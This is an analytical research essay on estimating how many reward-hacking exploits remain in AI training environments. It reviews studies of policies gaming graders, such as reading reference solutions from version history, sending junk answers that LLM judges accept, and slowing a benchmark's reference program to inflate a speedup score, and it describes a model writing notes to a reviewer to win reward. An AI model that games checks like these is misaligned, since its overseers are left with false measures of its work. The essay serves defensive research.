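| Condition | Measured at rounds 0, 2, 5 (%) | Exponential forecast for 10, 15 (%) | Reciprocal forecast for 10, 15 (%) | Measured at 10, 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted | 30.1, 18.3, 13.1 | 5.6, 2.5 | 8.3, 6.2 | 12.7, 12.1 |
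| Hinted | 18.3, 10.5, 7.2 | 2.8, 1.1 | 4.5, 3.3 | 7.2, 5.2 |
| Verifier-aware | 96.1, 76.8, 72.9 | 54.5, 42.0 | 58.1, 49.2 | 67.0, 63.1 |

Both curves forecast too much improvement in every condition. By round 15, the measured unhinted rate was nearly five times the exponential forecast and twice the reciprocal one. The reciprocal curve came closer each time, as one would expect if some exploits were much harder to find than others. The three conditions use the same repaired environments, so they aren't independent confirmations.

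A curve that declines exponentially to a floor does much better. Fitted to the first three unhinted rates, it levels off at 11.7 percent and predicts 11.8 and 11.7 percent for the last two. This resembles the two-class example, in which Luna soon found one group of exploits and almost never found another, which Opus 5 could find. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the curve has three adjustable constants and so passes exactly through the three fitted points, and because its form was chosen in light of the later results.

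Chance could account for some of the misses. With 102 tasks, the measured unhinted rates late in the run have a standard error of about three percentage points. The reciprocal forecast for round 10 was too low by only about four points, but the exponential forecast for round 15 was too low by almost ten, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Rounds are also a poor measure of testing time. Once Luna had made at least one accepted repair on a task, three failed attacks in a round could end work on it, and the task's later rounds then involved no testing. Some of the flattening may therefore be due to testing having stopped rather than exploits being hard to find.

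Most importantly, attack success rates are not discovery times. Luna found the exploits and Opus 5 measured what was left, so the rates combine two testers with different abilities. A single success rate could also reflect either one easy exploit or several obscure ones. The 102 tasks were all ones that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the level at which the rates flattened may not hold for other environments. To fit a growth model properly, an analyst would need the time of every attack attempt, including failures, and a record of which exploit each success used.

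## A policy that reinforces what it finds

Unlike a human tester, a policy in training repeats the exploits it finds. A successful exploit therefore takes up a growing share of the rollouts and leaves fewer for finding anything else. The discovery curve then flattens, and a growth model fitted to a flat curve estimates that few exploits are left.

In the earlier example of 40 equally hard exploits, suppose the policy has found 20 after 10,000 rollouts, and one of them then spreads to 95 percent of rollouts without anyone repairing it. Only 500 of the next 10,000 rollouts still test the environment, so the policy finds 0.7 new exploits on average instead of 10. Goel and Okumoto's model, fitted to a typical record of all 20,000 rollouts, estimates 21 exploits in total, with less than one still to find, when 19 actually remain. If engineers then close the dominant exploit and the policy searches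 as it did at the start, the next 10,000 rollouts will yield about 10 new exploits, compared with the model's forecast of 0.4.

An analyst could correct this record by counting only the rollouts that don't use the dominant exploit. Counted this way, the policy made about 21 discoveries in 10,500 rollouts, which matches the original curve. The correction works only if the remaining rollouts search as widely as before, and training may narrow their search too.

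### Why one exploit crowds out the rest

Much of the evidence comes from a training method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy attempts each prompt several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. Attempts that score above average become more likely, and those below average become less likely. The strength of this push is the attempt's *advantage*. In a group of eight responses marked right or wrong, if a share *q* of them pass, each passing response has an advantage of

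√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The advantage is 1.9 when a fifth of responses pass, 0.3 when 90 percent pass and zero when all of them do. If a policy finds a new exploit in a group where the other seven responses all pass by using an old one, the new exploit earns full reward but training does not reinforce it. It counts as a discovery, but it may not appear again for a long time, and a monitor that misses some uses may never detect it.

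Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a more general result for GRPO and two related methods. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training strengthens or weakens together. Under conditions that match common training settings, almost all of the policy's probability for a given prompt is likely to end up on one strategy. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but this doesn't prevent the concentration if the best strategy's reward is sufficiently higher than the second best's. The experiments covered mathematics, science and coding problems, not exploits, but the definition of a strategy doesn't exclude them.

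### Predicting which exploit spreads first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether measurements made before training can predict which exploit will spread. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. Judges like this sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The study covers 14 such patterns and seven judges.

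Before each run, the researchers measured how often the starting policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 responses in a training step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per step. For example, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of responses and that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 3.

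The original model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them. They first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these percentages between runs, so a pattern that was common in one run could be rare in another with the same judge.

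A pattern spread in 12 of the 36 main runs, by the study's standard of a sustained rise. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The researchers then ran two more tests, with predictions recorded in advance. In four runs, they used a rule that rejected one pattern, to imitate a repair. In six others, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures ranked them differently.

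| Runs | Correct by exposure | Correct by judge's acceptance rate alone | Correct by policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs in which a pattern spread | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one pattern rejected | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two patterns planted | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Exposure also predicted when the rise began, which was at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. A pattern with an exposure of 2, for example, would start to spread at about step 140. Individual runs typically differed from this formula by a third to a half. The inverse relation would be expected if a pattern needed a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spread, although the actual number varied from 234 to 804.

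### Discovery rates and the race to spread

Dividing exposure by 256 gives the chance that one response earns reward through the pattern, which is the classical per-exploit discovery rate at the start of the run. The study therefore supports one part of the classical model, that exploits have their own rates and these differ widely. For known exploits, a team can measure these rates before training.

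However, the study did not date discoveries in the classical sense. A pattern with an exposure of 2 should first earn reward within the first step or two, more than a hundred steps before it spreads. Within a few dozen steps, a discovery curve based on first rewarded uses would probably have included most of the patterns that the judge accepts.

The order of discovery is also much harder to predict than the order of spreading. In one of the two-pattern runs, the exposures were 3.33 and 1.35. At constant rates, the weaker pattern would have a 29 percent chance of earning the first reward but almost no chance of reaching 300 rewards first, because the total wait for 300 rewards varies by only about 6 percent. Exposure thus predicted the order well in the main runs because that order depended on which pattern first reached several hundred rewards, and most of the luck averages out over that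 many.

The rates did not stay constant during that race. Before the winning patterns spread, they earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting exposure in the main runs and 2.1 to 3.4 times in the two-pattern runs. Planted patterns that the judge rejected tended to fade from the policy's responses.

The patterns were not independent either. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. On hard problems, ten patterns above that level also failed to spread, nine of them in runs where a pattern with higher exposure spread. A log that recorded only sustained rises would have shown one or two exploits per run, regardless of how many the judge had.

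### Repairs, takeovers and easy problems

Rejecting the leading pattern did little to delay the exploitation. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally spread, another spread only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In one run, this was the pattern with the highest remaining exposure. In the other, the judge accepted the pattern with the highest remaining exposure 30 percent of the time, hardly more than its 26 percent acceptance rate for the starting policy's responses. Training therefore barely favored that pattern, its frequency stayed flat, and the pattern with the third-highest exposure spread instead.

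In six runs, a second pattern spread later without any repair, and in each the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first winner. In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern started to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second patterns in those runs had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

Group comparison explains these takeovers. Early in a run most responses fail, so an accepted pattern usually beats the group average, and the pattern that collects rewards fastest gains most. Once that pattern makes up most of the group, the average is close to its acceptance rate. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then displace it, and only if the policy still produces that pattern. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the responses, so the first pattern remained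 dominant.

No pattern spread in any of the 12 runs on easy problems. The starting model had solved these in five to seven of eight attempts, compared with one or two of eight for the hard problems. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4, which on hard problems would predict a rise before step 30. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, but honest answers also passed often on easy problems, so a rewarded exploit had less than half the advantage it had on hard ones. The two sets also came from different sources, which could explain part of the difference. A team that recorded only sustained rises might declare a judge sound after training on easy problems, then see exploits of the same flaws spread on harder tasks.

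Planting the patterns made them far more frequent than they would naturally be. Planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3 to 3.8 percent in the two-pattern runs. Without planting, even a judge that accepted every pattern would give all 14 together an exposure of only 0.03. The timing formula would then predict a rise after about 11,000 steps, but nobody has tested it near that range. In three runs without planted patterns, nothing spread within 300 steps. The experiment shows how known exploits compete once a policy produces them regularly. It doesn't show how long a policy takes to produce an exploit for the first time, which is what a growth model has to forecast.

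### When a known exploit becomes dominant

*SimHack* predicts the onset of a known kind of cheating, defined as the first step in a run at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. It draws on 325 runs in which two sizes of the Qwen3 language model learned to solve programming problems. Each environment had one of two loopholes. The first let the policy earn full reward by passing a test function it wrote itself, and the second let it hard-code the answers to examples in the prompt.

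For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, cheats or does something else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes, then adjusts the probabilities according to which outcomes earned more reward than their group's average. The sizes of these adjustments are fitted to real runs. Cheating on one problem can raise the probability of cheating on others, so this model drops the classical assumption of independence.

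After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight training setups of the larger one, with an average error of 11.3 percent. All eight involved the test-function loophole. The error for one setup was exactly zero, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset, and *SimHack* uses the last step of training as the onset in such cases. The average error for the other seven was 12.9 percent.

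Chance alone caused larger differences than that. Using the median of five real runs to forecast five more runs of the same setup gave an average error of 23.5 percent, and the error exceeded 40 percent for two of the setups. Chance would similarly affect a discovery record from a single run.

Four problem orderings chosen with the simulator's help also delayed onset by 96.6 percent on average, compared with four standard orderings. Onset came in fewer steps when the policy made more attempts per problem. But a step with 64 attempts per problem contains four times as much testing as a step with 16, so onset may not have come any earlier when measured in rollouts.

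A policy that cheated more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. This is compatible with the findings on exposure, because those compare patterns within a single run. But it means a team can't measure an exploit's exposure under one training setup and use it to predict onset under another.

*SimHack* doesn't estimate how many exploits remain. It needs a detector for the exploit in question and earlier runs in which a policy used it. An environment with a late predicted onset could still have dozens of exploits that nobody has seen.

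### Repetition without training

Models also repeat exploits when their weights are fixed. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had language models play series of ten Wordle games, with the answer to each game in a hidden file. The models remembered earlier games in the series. Two of the five models never read the file. The other three played 20 series each. They often needed several games to find the file, but after reading it once, they almost always read it again.

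Ten uses of an exploit in such a series are weak evidence that few others remain, because the first use may have led to the other nine. An estimate based on repeat uses should therefore treat rollouts with a shared memory as one test. The Wordle environment contained only one planted exploit, so the experiment can't show whether reusing it kept models from finding others. In separate tests with single games, most models cheated more as the games became harder. This agrees with the difference between easy and hard problems in training, but it must have a different cause, because these tests involved no group comparison.

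### Withholding reward for old discoveries

Ordinary reinforcement learning can keep finding the same few exploits even when restarted. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used it to test the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of NHL 26, an ice hockey game from Electronic Arts. They trained agents to score, hoping to expose weaknesses that players could abuse. Twenty runs from different random starts produced only two strategies, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven. A growth model fitted to these results would probably estimate a total of two exploits.

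The researchers then stopped rewarding strategies that earlier agents had found. A goal earned nothing if it used the same type of shot as a known strategy and came from within two meters of it. Each run trained an agent from scratch, and a strategy counted only if it scored at least 10 percent of the time. The first ten runs produced ten strategies, the next ten produced six and the last ten produced three. Goel and Okumoto's model, fitted to those counts, gives a total of about 23 strategies. This figure is rough because each run could add at most one strategy, which held down the early counts.

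Some of the 19 strategies may be legitimate ways to score, and a different distance rule would have changed the count. Still, when Fuchs and colleagues first used the method, six of the strategies it found matched exploits that human testers had already found. A second series of runs missed some strategies from the first and found others. The researchers therefore warn that a repair hasn't necessarily worked just because the exploit doesn't reappear.

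Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, blocked old discoveries during a single training run. Their policy proposed plans under simulated regulations, such as airline ticketing rules, and earned reward for profitable results. After each round, the system wrote a patch against every successful loophole, and plans that violated a patch earned nothing. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the policy found 12 to 65 loopholes per environment, and the totals kept growing throughout. Many later finds reworded an old mechanism to get around a patch, so a count of distinct mechanisms would probably have flattened sooner.

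In a larger set of 32 environments based on real regulations, the trained policy rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that authorities later closed, while the same model without training, given its own growing list of patches, rediscovered 43 percent. Reinforcement may therefore speed up discovery when repairs come quickly enough to keep the policy from settling on one exploit.

A *greybox* fuzzer saves inputs that reach new parts of a program and varies them, so its chance of finding a particular error increases as it runs. Estimates that assume this chance stays fixed are therefore wrong, an error known as *adaptive bias*. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that such estimates substantially understate the remaining risk. The fuzzer might have to run for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they imply.

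When a policy is stuck on one exploit, estimates also understate what remains, but for a different reason. The policy's chance of finding other exploits falls while the dominant one earns reward, and may recover after that exploit is repaired. According to *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, a greybox fuzzer's adaptive bias shrinks as discovery slows. A policy's bias may instead be largest when discovery slows, because settling on one exploit can cause the slowdown.

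## A tester whose capability rises

As training makes a policy more capable, the policy may also get better at finding exploits. It may find the same exploits sooner, in which case an analyst can correct a growth model by measuring testing time differently. Or it may start to find exploits that it had almost no chance of finding before. The number of *reachable exploits* then grows during the run, and no measure of testing time corrects for that. The two effects shift forecasts in opposite directions but can produce the same discovery record.

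### Faster discovery as a change of clock

Suppose that at time *t* the policy finds each remaining exploit at c(t) times its starting rate *b*. The discovery intensity is b·c(t) times the number remaining, so the expected number found, m, satisfies dm/dt = b·c(t)(a − m). Write C(t) for the integral of c from the start of testing to time *t*. Dividing both sides by a − m and integrating gives −ln(1 − m/a) = bC(t), and therefore

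m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bC(t))).

This is Goel and Okumoto's curve with C(t) in place of *t*. C(t) is how much testing the policy would have needed at its starting capability to do the work it had done by time *t*. An analyst who knows c can replace each discovery time *t* with C(t) and fit the ordinary model.

If the policy's discovery rates double every 5,000 rollouts in the earlier environment with 40 equally hard exploits, the first 10,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 21,600 at the starting capability. The policy then finds 31 exploits on average instead of 20. Plotted against these equivalent rollouts, the discoveries follow the classical curve again.

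The same substitution works in the other classical models. In Musa and Okumoto's model, it replaces a logarithm of *t* with a logarithm of C(t), so if capability grows exponentially, the curve of cumulative discoveries approaches a straight line. With θ = 0.031 and capability doubling every 10,000 rollouts, the policy would settle at about 22 discoveries per 10,000 rollouts and stay at that rate indefinitely, because rising capability brings rarer exploits within reach as the easier ones run out.

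All of this requires c to multiply every exploit's rate by the same factor, which is a strong assumption. A policy that improves at arithmetic will be quicker to exploit a hint that hides the answer in a three-step calculation, but no quicker to exploit one that states the answer directly. If capability helps more with some exploits than with others, each exploit needs its own time scale.

### One curve, many possible totals

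An analyst who doesn't know c can't determine the total from the discovery record. Let m(t) be the average discovery curve up to the end of testing at time *T*, and choose any total *a* greater than m(T). Then set

bC(t) = −ln(1 − m(t)/a).

Substituting this into the formula for the expected number found gives back m(t) exactly. Differentiating it gives the per-exploit discovery rate,

b·c(t) = m′(t)/(a − m(t)),

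which is the discovery intensity divided by the number remaining. This is never negative, so it is a legitimate rate. The average curve completely determines a Poisson process, so models with different totals assign the same probability to every possible record. Even the records of a thousand identical runs would not distinguish them.

Suppose the policy finds ten exploits at a steady pace over 10,000 rollouts. If there were *a* exploits to begin with, the discovery rate per remaining exploit must have risen by a factor of a/(a − 10) to keep that pace as fewer remained.

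| Total exploits | Remaining | Rise in per-exploit rate during the record | New exploits in the next 10,000 rollouts if capability stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | Elevenfold | 1.0 |
| 20 | 10 | Twofold | 6.3 |
| 100 | 90 | 11 percent | 9.5 |

All three rows fit the record equally well. They also give the same discovery intensity at its end, one exploit per 1,000 rollouts, so a forecast for the next few hundred rollouts hardly depends on which row is used. For a longer forecast, the analyst has to know how much the policy improved. An 11 percent rise in capability implies 90 remaining exploits and a twofold rise implies 10, but an 11 percent rise would be hard to detect in any test of capability.

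Jelinski and Moranda's model has the same problem. If c can take any form, the discovery times carry no information about the total, *N*, so only the number found can be used to estimate it. The likelihood is then highest when *N* equals the number found, so the maximum likelihood estimate would be that no exploits remain, whatever the record.

Knowing that the policy never got worse helps a little, because it can put an upper limit on the total number of exploits. Suppose a discovery curve levels off exactly as the Goel-Okumoto model's does with a total of 30. Any larger total would require the per-exploit discovery rate to have fallen during testing, which can't happen if the policy never got worse, so 30 is an upper limit. But this argument holds only if all exploits are equally hard to find, because the average rate also falls when a constant policy uses up the easy ones. In the earlier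 environment with 20 easy and 20 hard exploits, it would have given an upper limit of 23 when the true total was 40.

The effects of unequal exploits and rising capability can cancel out. In Littlewood's model, the expected number of exploits found is N(1 − (β/(β + C))^α) on the converted clock. If C(t) grows as β(exp(bt/α) − 1), this reduces to N(1 − exp(−bt)), the curve for equal exploits and a constant tester. The simplest model could then fit perfectly in an environment that violates two of its assumptions. The estimated total would be correct in this case, but the forecast would fail as soon as capability stopped growing.

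### Exploits that become reachable

An exploit may require a skill that the policy doesn't yet have, such as searching a package cache or replacing a function while a program runs. Until the policy acquires that skill, its rate of discovering the exploit is practically zero, and multiplying the rate by any c(t) doesn't change that.

Suppose 12 exploits are reachable from the start of a run and another 20 become reachable after step 1,000. The policy finds each reachable exploit at a rate of 0.003 per step. By step 1,000, it has found 11.4 exploits on average, and a correct fit to those steps gives a total of 12.

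| Training steps | New exploits expected | Forecast from a correct fit to the first 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,001 to 1,500 | 16.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,501 to 2,000 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

The fit forecasts about 0.6 more exploits by step 2,000, but about 19.6 are expected. The 20 later exploits had no effect on the first 1,000 steps, so more careful fitting wouldn't have helped. More testing at that stage wouldn't have helped either, because the policy could have searched for another million steps without finding any of them.

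After step 2,000, an analyst could reproduce the whole curve with a fixed total of 32 exploits by rescaling time. The discovery rate per exploit would have to fall thirteenfold over the first 1,000 steps and then jump 34-fold. A steadily improving policy is unlikely to behave like that, so a rough idea of its progress would be enough to reject this explanation. But the analyst would have needed to know about the jump in advance to make a useful forecast at step 1,000.

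Exploits may also become reachable gradually. If two more become reachable every 100 steps, and the policy again finds each at a rate of 0.003 per step, discovery settles at 20 per 1,000 steps, with an average of only about seven reachable exploits still undiscovered. Doubling the number of rollouts per step would roughly halve that number but would hardly change the long-run pace of discovery, which depends on how fast the policy acquires skills. In a growth model, the pace of discovery depends on the amount of testing, so fitting one to this record would be misleading.

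In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the structure of the task sets the threshold. The share of runs with an exploit was low for tasks of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. In the benchmark's core tasks, the fifth and sixth steps involve hidden data or a grader that recomputes the result. The rise was much steeper in models trained mainly by reinforcement learning. A policy that learns to complete longer tasks would reach these steps more often, and might find new exploits there without becoming better at cheating. A policy may also be too weak to reach any exploit. The small model that Lyu and colleagues trained almost never produced their exploit patterns until they planted them.

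### S-shaped curves and infinite estimates

If capability rises quickly enough, the discovery curve first steepens and then flattens as the exploits run out, giving it an S shape. The S may be too shallow to notice. In the example with 40 exploits and capability that doubles every 5,000 rollouts, the discovery intensity peaks at 5,000 rollouts. The expected discoveries in the first four blocks of 2,500 rollouts are 7.5, 8.3, 8.2 and 7.1, which looks like a steady pace.

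In a growth model, a steady pace of discovery implies that testing has barely reduced the number of exploits left to find. Fitted to a typical record of those 10,000 rollouts, Goel and Okumoto's model estimates a total of about 520 exploits and forecasts 29 discoveries in the next 10,000 rollouts, although only nine exploits remain. In nearly half of all runs, the estimated total is infinite.

When rising capability only speeds up discovery, the fitted total tends to be too high. When it makes new exploits reachable, a fit made before the change is too low, and one made afterward can be far too high. In the threshold example, fitting a typical record of all 2,000 steps gives a total of about 76 exploits, with 45 still to find, but only one actually remains unless the policy crosses another threshold.

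An infinite estimate may therefore mean that the tester has changed, but chance, exploits exposed by repairs, added environments and better detectors can also produce one. An analyst can rule out some of these causes by checking the dates of repairs and detector updates, but needs separate evidence about the policy to show that it improved.

### Two attackers on the same tasks

Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, compares two Anthropic models as attackers. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 produced at least one successful exploit on 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 of them in three separate runs, an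 average of 57.8 percent.

A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference fix. Rajan first compared each passing patch with the reference line by line, and another model then wrote a script that ran both on 6 to 12 inputs. Without these checks, Sonnet 4's score would have been 28.6 percent, because all 14 of its apparent successes would have counted, including three that passed only with the correct fix.

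A patch can differ from the reference and still be valid, so a stricter count includes only patches that differ on an input described in the bug report. That lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5. The stronger model's rate is a little over two and a half times the weaker one's by either count, so the comparison doesn't depend much on the definition of an exploit.

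The result depends on what the attackers were shown. They saw part of the reference fix, which a policy in training normally wouldn't, and Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0 percent when Rajan withheld it. There is no such figure for Sonnet 4. The sample also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, and nobody read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5 to confirm that they were wrong.

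Even if the gap is real, the audit doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 finds exploits faster or can exploit tasks that Sonnet 4 can't. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 35 tasks across three runs. The published counts imply that it exploited 21 of these in all three runs, eight in two and six in only one, so further runs would probably add few. Rajan reports only one comparable run by Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4 had a 31 percent chance of exploiting each of the 35 tasks, it would exploit about 11 per run and about 30 across five runs. A difference in speed would then explain the gap. If repeated runs exploited only the same 11 tasks, the rest would be beyond Sonnet 4's ability. Running Sonnet 4 several more times would help to settle this, and the three Sonnet 5.5 runs and their ablation together cost only about ten dollars.

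### When a weak attacker runs out of exploits

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested what a weak attacker misses. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, to attack and repair the KernelBench tasks. The attacker could learn from its failures, and work on a task ended after three failed attempts in a round, as in the later study by Zeng and colleagues.

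Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each provided 49 attacks to test the result. They received no hints and couldn't read the verifier. The researchers varied whether the weak attacker could read the verifier and whether repairs made on one task carried over to the others.

| Setup for the weak attacker | Round at which it found nothing more | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success (%) | Claude Opus 4.7's success (%) |
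|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | | 76 | 61 |
| No access to the verifier, no shared repairs | 2 | 20 | 61 |
| No access, shared repairs | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Access, no shared repairs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Access and shared repairs | Still finding exploits after 14 | 0 | 0 |

The weak attacker that stopped finding exploits soonest also left the most undiscovered. It had no access to the verifier or to other tasks' repairs, and it stopped finding exploits at round 2. A growth model fitted to its discoveries would have estimated that few or no exploits remained, but Opus 4.7 still succeeded as often as it had before any repairs.

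The bottom rows show that a weak model doesn't always produce this result. There, the same Gemini 3 Flash had access to the verifier and shared repairs, and this information made up for its lower capability. It reduced both stronger models' success to zero by round 8 and kept finding exploits that appeared neither in those models' attempts nor in public reports of KernelBench cheating.

One of those exploits targeted the KernelBench score, which divides the running time of a reference program by that of the submission. On a task about image-like 3D data, the weak attacker read this formula in the verifier, located the reference program in memory and made it do useless extra work before each timing. The measured speedup was 93,862-fold. No attacker found this exploit in 49 attempts without access to the verifier, though Zhong and colleagues point out that a clever attacker could have guessed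 it from the scoring formula alone. Those 49 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent per attempt, so the exploit could have been unreachable without that access or merely rare.

The attack rates of zero might not hold against an attacker that could respond to the repaired verifier. The researchers collected the stronger models' attacks once, before the repairs, and ran the same programs against each version. All of the figures in the table come from one task, although the 100 KernelBench tasks share a verifier. The final repairs initially rejected every honest solution, because the procedure had checked the repairs against a reference that never used the standard way of loading custom code. After the researchers relaxed two of the defenses, honest programs passed 98 percent of the time for Gemini and 92 percent for Opus, and the attack rates stayed at zero.

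On 77 more varied command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, the weak attacker's repairs reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 39 to 17 percent. Some exploits there couldn't be closed. For example, one task asked the agent to overwrite a file securely, and the verifier couldn't distinguish that from an ordinary deletion. For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues later found that Claude Opus 5 never succeeded against the hardened tasks without hints but succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts when it could read the verifier. The hardened tasks therefore still contained exploits, which the model could find once it had that information.

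Zhong and colleagues consider the method best suited to an attacker of the same generation as the policy, since models with similar training are likely to find similar attacks. That is plausible at the start of a run, but the attacker would resemble the policy less as training went on, unless the team updated the attacker too.

### Newer models and older environments

A flaw that was harmless when its environment was built can become an exploit once agents are able to use it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for such exploits in 3,810 successful attempts from five benchmarks. They counted a violation when the log contained evidence that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that all the compared models had passed, the share of attempts with a violation rose from 24 percent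 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, and from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol.

The newer models cheated on many tasks where the older ones had not. Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 did not, and Opus 4.7 cheated on one where Fable 5 did not. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.1, the figures were 70 and one. The most common violation by far was reading the reference solution from the code's version history, so the newer models may have learned one exploit and applied it widely. If exploits are grouped by mechanism, dozens of these tasks would add only one exploit to the discovery curve.

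The rate then fell to 11 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. A few percentage points of the fall for Fable 5.1 came from tasks that it no longer passed at all. The researchers caution that access to version history and the internet may have differed between the models' tests, so they don't attribute the fall to better-behaved models. Whatever the cause, c(t) has to cover more than ability, because a policy that could use an exploit but doesn't try has a low discovery rate for it, and further training could raise that rate again.

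*SpecBench* (2026) offers further evidence that capability doesn't always increase exploitation. It gives coding agents one set of tests to work with and measures how much worse their programs do on a hidden set. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, though even the most capable had one. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones fell behind on the hidden tests because their programs lacked the underlying structure that real use requires. Since this gap may reflect incomplete work as much as deliberate shortcuts, it is a poor measure of how many distinct exploits a model could find.

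Benchmark maintainers also find faults unrelated to cheating. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had gone through human review, AI-assisted review and a search for exploits before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. The researchers eventually found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 57 percent of those, the instructions and the tests disagreed, often in ways that made the tests reject valid work. Another 43 percent had broken because software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed.

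Exploits and unfairly rejected work both complicate a forecast. More capable agents find valid solutions that the designers didn't foresee, so reports of rejected work may rise along with reports of exploits. An analyst who counts all defects together would get a curve that mixes the two. Outside changes can also add faults while the tester's capability stays the same, and the resulting curve could look just like one from an improving tester.

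Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro V2, with a single attempt in each of two settings. Using the same procedure on Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan found exploits in only two of 62 tasks, and only when the attacker could read the verifier. These results are specific to Sonnet 5.5, and a later model could find more.

### One policy at successive checkpoints

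Comparisons between finished models only approximate what happens to one policy during training. Two models may differ in size, training data and safety training as well as in capability, and developers may have trained the newer one specifically not to cheat. A policy in training changes in smaller steps, and its earlier rewards shape what it tries next. Comparing checkpoints (saved copies) of a single policy would be a closer approximation.

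In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) treated training time as one form of capability, along with model size, action precision and observation noise. They tested agents in four environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned a higher measured reward while doing worse at the real task. In some cases, the change came suddenly at a particular level of capability, much as the threshold example assumes. But the study tracked how far measured and true reward diverged, not how many exploits the agents found, and a sudden divergence could come from one exploit or many.

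Liu and colleagues provide the closest test of a policy against its own starting point. Their trained policy led the untrained model by 18 percentage points in rediscovering historical loopholes when the untrained model was given a growing list of patches. The lead shrank to 7.5 points when the untrained model produced the same number of plans without any patches. Most of the apparent benefit of training therefore disappears when the untrained model uses a better search method. On planted loopholes, the untrained model did better than the trained one in 20 environments with fictional settings (61 percent to 52) and worse in 20 other environments (44 percent to 52). Training may have somewhat extended the range of loopholes the policy could find, but the effect was not large or consistent.

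*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add caveats to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this and changed the environments. The checkpoints before and after evidently behaved differently, but that doesn't show a rise in capability. The earlier policy may have been able to write such notes but not yet have received enough reward for them.

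The environments were changing during that period as well as the tester. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than it could fix them. It froze its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of them for broken tasks as well as reward hacking. In a later assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A discovery curve from such a run would combine the effects of new environments, better monitoring and a more capable policy.

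None of these studies counts the distinct exploits that successive checkpoints can find. *SimHack* comes with step-by-step records of 19.3 million rollouts, but each of its environments has one known loophole, so the records can't show new ones becoming reachable. A direct test would give each of several frozen checkpoints the same number of rollouts in an unchanged environment. If later checkpoints found the same exploits sooner, a change of clock might be enough. If they found exploits that earlier ones kept missing, the number of reachable exploits would probably have grown. Being sure would take many rollouts, because a checkpoint that misses an exploit 1,000 times could still have a discovery rate of 3 per 1,000, which is high enough that a training run would be likely to find the exploit within its first thousand rollouts.

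## Models that allow the tester to change

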